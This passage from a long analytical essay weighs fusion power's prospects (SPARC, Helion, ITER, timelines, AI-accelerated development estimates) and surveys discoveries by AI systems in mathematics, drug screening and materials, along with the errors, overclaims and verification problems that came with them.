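If the pressure ratio stays the same, doubling the field gives 16 times as much power from each cubic metre.

ITER's magnetic field is 5.3 tesla, according to a presentation by its chief scientist, Alain Becoulet. SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building near Boston, is designed for up to 12.2 tesla, according to Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*. If both machines had the same pressure ratio, SPARC's power density would be about 28 times ITER's, or (12.2 / 5.3)⁴ times as high. The same power could then come from a machine about a third as wide, although pressure ratios in real designs aren't exactly equal.

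A smaller machine is cheaper and quicker to build, but it makes the neutron problem worse. If the width falls to a third and the power stays the same, about nine times as many neutrons hit each square metre of wall.

The magnets rely on high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance in much stronger fields than older superconductors can. Two physicists at IBM in Zurich, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, discovered the first of them in 1986. A material from the same family, discovered a year later, produced one of the ten large jumps in AI Impacts' study. It is a brittle ceramic, and manufacturers needed decades to learn to make it into long, flexible tape.

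Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested its first large prototype magnet in 2021, 35 years after the discovery. Shankland, who works for the company, says it has since tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets and found them nearly identical. He adds that outside experts had doubted the magnets more than the plasma physics.

A physicist in 1980 could have calculated how much a stronger field would help, but nobody knew of a material that could produce it continuously. As with Tsiolkovsky's rocket, something people understood in principle still depended on an undiscovered idea. Fusion researchers might have spent far more money improving their old magnets without finding it.

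### Where fusion stands in late 2026

SPARC is probably the tokamak closest to producing more fusion energy than it takes to heat the plasma. In January 2026, Joe Paluska, marketing chief of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, said it was about 70% complete and would switch on in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026). By the end of July it was about 80% complete, but chief executive Bob Mumgaard gave no new completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. If work continues at the same pace, SPARC will be ready around autumn 2027. These percentages are a crude guide, since the last steps of assembly may be the hardest.

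The machine will not produce net fusion energy as soon as it is switched on, because the operators plan to start with simple, low-power plasmas and work up to a Q above 1. They have designed it for a Q above 10, so it could perform much worse than expected and still reach a Q above 1.

A power station called ARC would follow. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says ARC will turn 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts of net electricity and could supply the grid in the early 2030s. The company has published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics, but they identify areas where data from SPARC would reduce the uncertainty.

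Helion, another American company, made a bolder promise when it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from its first power station, Orion, in 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that Helion now promises only "initial operations" that year on its website. One of its executives has said the full 50 megawatts won't arrive in 2028. The contract requires Helion to connect Orion to the grid by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether this includes supplying electricity.

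The company has also lowered the goal for its earlier prototype, Polaris, from producing "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". Polaris would meet the new goal if it turned any fusion energy into electricity, even if it consumed more electricity than it produced. Helion originally suggested that the prototype could produce net electricity as soon as 2024.

In February 2026, Helion announced that Polaris was the first private machine to achieve measurable fusion of deuterium and tritium, and that its plasma had reached 150 million °C, according to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. But the plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas calculates that such a reactor probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. The physicist Karl Lackner doubts that the fuel nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's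 approach requires. Helion replies that it can recover electricity more efficiently than critics assume and finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. Polaris has not yet shown that this works well enough for a power station.

ITER is much further away. The Next Web's *ITER troubles expose need for fusion between startups and governments* (2024) reports that the reactor is due to be switched on in 2034 and to produce fusion energy in 2039. The goal is then to reach a Q of at least 10 for 300 to 500 seconds at a time.

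Investors have become more enthusiastic despite these delays. Private fusion companies raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025, according to PitchBook data reported by Antena 3. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* that Helion's round reached that amount in September. Governments still pay for most of the work. In *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's contribution to ITER, puts public money at about 78% of the funding it identified in five leading economies.

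Becoulet sees no chance that a fusion plant will join the grid within the next five to ten years. He expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion energy in that time, but probably in bursts of no more than about 20 seconds, which no grid operator would want. He doubts that fusion will become part of the energy mix before the last decade of this century.

Becoulet isn't neutral, because he works for a public project that private companies hope to overtake, but the companies have an even stronger reason to promise early dates. In a 2026 industry survey, 32 of 45 respondents said they could supply commercial energy by 2040. John Holdren, a former science adviser to President Obama, would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050, according to Dagens PS's *Fusionsboom*. SPARC could soon show that Becoulet is too pessimistic about the physics, but we would learn much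 less from it about tritium or about walls that have to last for years.

### What AI has done for fusion

AI has mostly helped researchers get more out of machines and simulations they already had. An accurate simulation of a plasma can take weeks on a supercomputer. Researchers can run such a simulation many times with different settings, then train an AI model to predict its results with a fraction of the computation. Griffin and colleagues describe a further step in which programs such as TORAX combine models of different parts of the plasma.

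AI can also help control the plasma. Sensors measure it, and a control system adjusts the magnets in response. Researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from the results of its own actions, to find better ways of controlling the magnets and to reduce disruptions. AI models can already identify past disruptions with high accuracy. A power station would need them to predict new ones early enough for operators to prevent them, and they can't yet do this reliably on more powerful machines.

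Other models estimate how well a new reactor wall material would withstand radiation over its lifetime. This could save researchers from making many poor candidates, but they would still have to test the best ones.

Griffin and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about what holds this work back and found that the main shortage was of usable data. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, closed in 2023 after 40 years of experiments. Most of its data is raw and unchecked, and the context is often recorded only in scientists' logbooks. One expert called the data a "stranded asset". Releasing it may require agreement from several European institutions. Griffin and colleagues propose opening at least 30% of it by 2028.

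JET's data is an overhang in the sense of a resource left idle for lack of a method, although using it would take permission and cleaning as well as better algorithms. Its value is hard to judge. The carefully checked datasets that researchers now use may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand experiments. Because experiments are expensive, scientists prefer ones that are unlikely to fail, so much of the data comes from similar conditions. More data of this kind would teach AI systems little about conditions that no machine has yet produced.

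Griffin and colleagues also mention long embargoes on new results, old simulation programs and a shortage of software engineers. AI workers could help with the last two quite soon. But the scientists and institutions that control the data decide when to release it, and getting data on new conditions requires new experiments.

### Estimating the time with Epoch's method

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI proposes that forecasters define a particular technology, make explicit assumptions about AI, and then estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology. Forecasts of total economic output can't replace this method, because an economy could grow a hundredfold without anyone building that technology. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Binder's design for fast-growing solar power.

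Forecasts of fusion power depend heavily on how it is defined. In 2026, the company Realta Fusion lit several light bulbs with electricity drawn directly from a hot plasma. But the reactor used simplified fuel, and the electricity came from energy the operators had put in, not from fusion. A forecast of "electricity from a fusion machine" could therefore have come true already. A stricter definition would require a plant to supply 400 megawatts of net electricity for a year and make its own tritium.

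Suppose that without AI such a plant would take 20 years. Researchers and engineers would spend a third of that time on design and analysis, and two-thirds on construction and testing. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show which assumptions about AI matter.

If AI could do all the thinking instantly and nothing else changed, the programme would still take two-thirds of 20 years, or about 13 years.

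Robots might speed up the construction. In the table, construction takes 8.3 years and testing takes 5. Testing consists of two years in which engineers try different designs in turn, and three years in which parts have to survive under neutrons. The robots build four times as fast as people, and in the last row they build four test machines, so that engineers can try the different designs at once:

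| What AI provides | Design (years) | Construction (years) | Testing (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 20 |
| Unlimited thinking | 0 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Unlimited thinking and robot builders | 0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Unlimited thinking, robot builders and parallel test machines | 0 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.6 |

With all three, the programme is about 3.6 times as fast. The assumption about robots is reasonable, since Chinese companies can already build some factories about three times as fast as most Western ones. The endurance test would then be the longest step. Engineers could shorten it with a stronger neutron source, but they would have to build that source first.

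The table may understate AI's effect because it leaves out experiments that better thinking could make unnecessary. Suppose the 13.3 years of physical work cover two machines, a demonstration machine like SPARC and then a power station like ARC. If AI could simulate the demonstration machine accurately enough, developers could skip building it and finish in 6.7 years without robots.

Whether this gamble saves time depends on how reliable the simulation is. If each attempt to build the power station directly had a 50% chance of working, the owners would need two attempts on average, and the expected time would again be 13.3 years. At 80%, it would be 8.3 years. Simulations are not yet that reliable. Griffin and colleagues note that when a simulation disagrees with an experiment, researchers often can't tell where the mistake is.

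Epoch AI argues that forecasters can make such estimates even if nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do, by starting with AI systems that match the best human experts. If a billion of those could develop a technology in a few years, smarter systems could too. Otherwise, forecasters could still use the calculation to identify what smarter systems would have to do differently. For fusion, they would mainly have to find designs that need less construction or that engineers can test more quickly.

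The 2029 date in *AI 2027* would therefore be hard to meet under the strict definition, even using the fastest row of the table, unless much of the construction were already done. It would be much easier to meet if "fusion power" only meant net energy from the plasma and SPARC worked.

### Whether fusion is an overhang

An optimist could regard fusion as an overhang that AI is about to release, and some evidence supports this view. NIF researchers recently increased neutron yield by up to 2.2 times without using more laser energy. The shell around the fuel contains a thin layer of tungsten, and simulations suggested that the layer's sharp edges caused the shell to mix with the fuel. The researchers therefore made the amount of tungsten rise and fall gradually, and two experiments with the new shell supported this explanation.

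So a valuable change went unused at one of the best-equipped fusion laboratories in the world. The efficient-search claim is weaker in a field like this, because only the few people with access to such a laser can test their ideas on it. AI systems that searched simulations more thoroughly would probably find further improvements. Breaking even with NIF's present lasers would take about six more improvements of that size, each multiplying the gain from those before it.

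Sceptics can answer that fusion shows how little it helps to know that something is possible. Seventy years of work haven't produced a single power station, and the remaining obstacles include tritium supply and damage to reactor walls as well as plasma physics. This is a good reason to expect delays for other complicated machines that exist only in principle. It is weaker evidence that those delays must be long, because for most of that time fusion researchers had few machines, almost no private investment and no high-temperature superconducting magnets.

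The next few years will help distinguish between these explanations. If money and magnets were the main obstacles, SPARC should produce net fusion energy soon after it starts, and private companies should make faster progress than governments did. If the companies keep missing their dates despite record funding, the sceptics' explanation will look more plausible.

In either case, fusion contains several kinds of overhang. The old data is an idle resource, the tungsten layer was an undiscovered idea, and the finished power station is still only a known possibility. AI can help with the first two quickly, but it needs robots, materials and time for the third.

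### Growth without fusion

Fast growth may not need fusion. Binder calculates that if energy were free, the maximum growth rate of his automated economy would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, so output would double in about five and a half months instead of seven. Steel and machine tools would then be scarce, and fusion can't supply those.

Real fusion plants would achieve less than this because their energy wouldn't be free. According to the Nature Energy study that Dagens PS describes, the plants' size, complexity and need for customised parts will probably make costs fall more slowly than supporters expect. Solar panels have none of these disadvantages, since factories can make millions of identical ones.

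However, Binder's figure of 1.15 is a favorable estimate for an economy without fusion, because it relies partly on fossil fuels. If today's solar panels replaced those fuels, the maximum growth rate would be only 0.48 a year, and output would double in about 17 months. Electricity would then be the tightest limit on growth, and free energy could make the economy grow about three times as fast. A better energy source would be very valuable, but it could be a better solar panel rather than fusion. If they worked as designed, Binder's thin, short-lived panels could double energy supply in about 16 days, which would remove most of the limit.

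Binder leaves fusion out of his design because he considers it speculative and expects large plants to take too long to build. The delay formula from his model shows how much this matters. Imagine a fusion plant so good that it repays everything used to build it within a month of starting, but takes three years to complete. Without the delay, fusion capacity could grow at a rate of 12 a year. With it, the growth rate is the solution of

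g = 12 × e^(−3g)

which is about 0.87 a year. Capacity would double only every nine or ten months, far more slowly than with Binder's panels.

Tritium supply could also limit the expansion. If a 1.1-gigawatt plant made 5% more tritium than it burned, it would gain about 3 kilograms a year. Linow says that starting a plant takes a few kilograms, so each plant could supply enough to start roughly one new plant a year. The fleet could then double about once a year, barely keeping up with an economy that doubled annually.

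Solar power would eventually run short of space. Covering all the world's land with Binder's panels would provide about 6,000 terawatts, compared with about 18 terawatts of energy use today. Even a tenth of the land would provide about 33 times today's use, enough for five doublings. Fusion might become important after that, but most of the growth Binder describes would already have happened.

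## What AI systems have found that people had missed

If people have missed valuable ideas that are within reach, AI systems that read widely and work cheaply should be finding them. These systems have made many discoveries since 2025, mostly in mathematics. But a discovery counts against the efficient-search claim only if people could have made it earlier and had a good reason to look for it.

### Two literatures that never met

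Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in "Undiscovered Public Knowledge" (1986) that the published literature can contain discoveries nobody has noticed. Suppose some papers establish that A causes B, and others establish that B causes C. If nobody reads both sets, nobody notices that A might cause C. In "Undiscovered Public Knowledge: A Ten-Year Update" (1996), Swanson and Smalheiser call such sets of papers complementary.

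Swanson's best-known case is Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten painfully. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. Together, the articles implied that fish oil might be a treatment, but no citations linked the two groups.

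Researchers at Albany Medical College then ran a controlled trial with 32 patients. Swanson reported in a later letter that they had concluded fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay the spasms. The trial was small, but it shows that reading alone can produce a medical idea worth testing. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated Swanson's discovery in *Toward discovery support systems* and developed computer methods for finding others.

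Such ideas stay hidden because there are too many pairs of literatures for people to check. If medicine had 10,000 specialised literatures, they would form about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2), and someone who checked one pair a day would need about 137,000 years. This may also explain Ke and colleagues' finding that neglected papers are usually rediscovered by another discipline.

Software that checked a million pairs a day would get through all 50 million in 50 days. But if one pair in a thousand suggested a treatment, doctors would have 50,000 treatments to test.

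### Small improvements on old records

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches among computer programs instead of papers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The process then repeats.

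AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices, which are tables of numbers, using fewer multiplications. The ordinary method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 matrices, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. In the 56 years since Strassen's result, nobody had done this with a method that also extends to larger matrices.

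This was an old gap in a subject that many people had studied, but the saving is only 2%. For very large matrices, mathematicians already had methods that are much faster in theory.

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The matches are hard to interpret, because people may already have found the best possible answers, or both people and AlphaEvolve may have missed better ones.

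The most informative evidence on the efficient-search claim comes from Google's own business. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing power. It also made one part of the software for training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, so its engineers had good reason to look for them, but they had missed them. However, the savings are small in percentage terms, as one would expect if people had already searched a profitable area fairly well.

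AlphaEvolve also needed a lot of human help. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people used it for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would steer it towards valid solutions.

### Forgotten answers and new proofs

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems in his papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects Erdős's problems on a website. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

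That month, an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, whose site listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". By "open" he meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers with solutions he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

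Finding those papers was still useful, because mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that others had already solved. The mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that AI's most immediate value to mathematics was in speeding up tedious work such as literature searches.

A Google DeepMind study in early 2026 had similarly mixed results. An AI system screened 700 problems marked open, and human experts evaluated its answers. The system settled 13 of the problems, but for eight of those it had only located a solution already in print, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The other five solutions seemed to be new. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, puts the number of new solutions at four. By either count, the system found new solutions to less than 1% of the problems.

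Some of the other early successes were also modest. Liu notes that Erdős problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, had appeared in a 2012 test used to choose China's team for a school mathematics competition. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor, and known methods were enough to solve it.

AI systems solved harder problems later in the year. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with a construction from algebraic number theory, a different part of mathematics. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. Days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

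#### Counting the failures

Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that most evidence of this kind did not come from controlled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the cost, the amount of human help and how much of the answer was already published.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test meant to address most of these complaints. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered among the hardest and most interesting of those still open in August 2026. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system gets one attempt at each, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

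*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other AI systems solved none. These scores may understate mathematical ability, since a system can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean.

Only two of the 68 attempts succeeded, but all 68 together could cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. A university would spend more than that on a few months of a mathematician's time, which might not produce a result.

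By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's project page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. OpenAI therefore published about one family for every eleven problems it gave the model.

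A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two relied on that one. It also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his specialty, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formally verified proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

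By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain possibly serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

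Liu, who helped develop an AI checking tool called OSVerify, reports that it found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints in one comparison. A mistake in a proof doesn't necessarily make its conclusion false, but these findings suggest that the proofs without Lean versions need careful checking.

A Lean proof can also leave doubt about the paper it accompanies. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

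#### Old tools in new places

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines how new the ideas in the release were, using 38 of the 372 families, chosen because they deal with prominent problems. The model repeatedly took an established method into a field where nobody seems to have used it. For example, it applied a 1983 theorem about functions to a question about infinite groups, and a 2009 theorem about computer circuits to a question about the prime factors of whole numbers.

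If those proofs are right, they resemble Swanson's fish oil hypothesis. The pieces had been in print for 17 and 43 years, but nobody had combined them. Weitzman's theory of growth through combining old ideas predicts missed combinations like these.

Other proofs seem to need new ideas. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that computers cannot efficiently find even approximate answers to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, told her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release that apparently nobody had understood it yet.

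Xie's judgements about novelty are provisional because AI systems did the initial reading and the survey did not verify the proofs. Credit is also a problem. Experts told Scientific American that, of ten results OpenAI released in August, two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Drugs and materials

Laboratory science has produced fewer clear cases, and one of the best is the antibiotic halicin. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained an AI model on about 2,300 molecules whose effect on the bacterium *E. coli* they had measured. They used the model to rank about 6,000 known compounds, many of them existing or abandoned drugs.

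The researchers tested 99 of the compounds that the model ranked highest, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with only two of the 63 it ranked lowest. Halicin, which was once a candidate diabetes drug, also cleared infections in mice, including one caused by bacteria that resist all the usual antibiotics. *Assessment of the Antibacterial Efficacy of Halicin against Pathogenic Bacteria* (Booq et al., 2021) later confirmed in another laboratory that halicin works against several species, though not all.

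An antibiotic had gone unnoticed in a collection of known chemicals, though a few weeks of testing could have revealed it. The efficient-search claim is weak here partly because new antibiotics earn companies little money. A drug that works in mice may still fail in people, and no model could remove the need to test it in them.

In 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory guided by AI, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

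They thought about two-thirds were probably known materials in which different atoms share the same positions at random. The AI system had predicted versions with each kind of atom in its own place, and its automatic analysis had misidentified the known materials as the predicted ones. The robots had made real materials, but specialists had to re-examine the data to identify them.

### Why people had missed them

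People had missed many of the early AI results on Erdős problems because they had made little effort to find them. Thomas Bloom says that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

It doesn't explain the later ones. Thomas Bloom regards the unit-distance problem and two others that AI solved, numbers 146 and 183, as famous problems on which mathematicians had written many papers. Moshkovitz and many others had also spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture.

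The Jacobian conjecture is an even clearer case. It dates from 1939 and says, roughly, that if a formula made of powers and products of variables scales every small region by the same factor, it never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample with three variables, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. A proof-checking program verified it within a day. (Liu adds that experts care mostly about the case with two variables, which is still open.)

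A counterexample that is easy to check can still be very hard to find. This one is a set of three formulas of degree 7, each with up to 120 terms. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3^360 possibilities, or about 10^172. People needed a good idea about where to look, so they may have been unable to find the answer in practice, even though anyone could have written it down.

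Much of the recent progress therefore seems to come from stronger AI. If so, it is compatible with the efficient-search claim, because a better searcher can find things nobody could find before. People may also have been only a few years from finding some of the results themselves. Three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours spread of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Aaronson writes that many of his colleagues had been closing in on another of OpenAI's results, about the limits of simple quantum circuits.

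Mathematics also has the unusual advantage that a computer can easily check an answer. AlphaEvolve needs a program that scores its attempts, and Lean lets an AI system discard wrong proofs without a person checking them. Halicin was similarly easier to test than A-Lab's results, because it is simple to see whether bacteria have stopped growing but much harder to tell whether a grey powder is a new material.

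The best explanation of the 2026 results is probably that strong AI systems were working on problems where answers were easy to check. Neglect better explains the results on halicin and the easy Erdős problems.

Another reason mathematics is a poor test of the efficient-search claim is that the claim assumes people profit from looking, and pure mathematicians rarely get rich from a proof. Even the most famous prizes are worth only $1 million. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), two mathematicians who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem themselves alleged that OpenAI had spent about $15 million of computing power on it. They also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denies. If the $15 million figure is even roughly right, no company would have paid for the search just to win the prize.

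Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis as a case where a large reward had not led anyone to the needed idea. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. Liu reports that the proof is a Lean file of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. If it is correct, people's long failure to prove the hypothesis was a poor guide to what AI could soon do. Byrnes also suggested that the proof might be short and simple, which this one is not, at least in its present form.

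### From a proof to a working machine

Mathematicians are finished once they have proved a theorem, but an engineer with a good idea for a battery still has to obtain the materials, make the battery, test how long it lasts and build a factory.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 ideas a day and ten of them are right. If they are proofs in Lean, a computer can find those ten almost immediately. If they are designs for solar panels that each need a two-year outdoor test, and a laboratory can test 20 at a time, testing one day's ideas would take 100 years. A better AI system could choose which designs to test first, but, like AlphaFold, it would need results from earlier experiments.

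Even a theorem about a useful task may not give anyone a better way to do it. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that computers can multiply two n × n matrices in roughly n^2.25 steps, compared with about n^2.37 for the best earlier methods. But Xie explains that the proof shows a fast method exists without giving one.

Another of the manuscripts breaks a barrier from the 1960s for computing the Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners use constantly. The usual method takes about n × log n steps. The new bound replaces log n with (log n)^0.9999999999999, though Aaronson says he may have the number of nines slightly wrong. The theorem is important, but for a billion data points, where log n is about 30 (in base 2), the change saves less than a trillionth of the work, which is too little for an engineer to notice.

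Software discoveries tend to have practical effects soonest, since a company can copy a better program to all its computers in a day. Google's 0.7% saving, for example, needed no new buildings. The mathematical results are therefore more relevant to an intelligence explosion than to an industrial one. But a new method for training AI may show its advantage only in a large model, as the Transformer did, so researchers would still need chips and time to test it.
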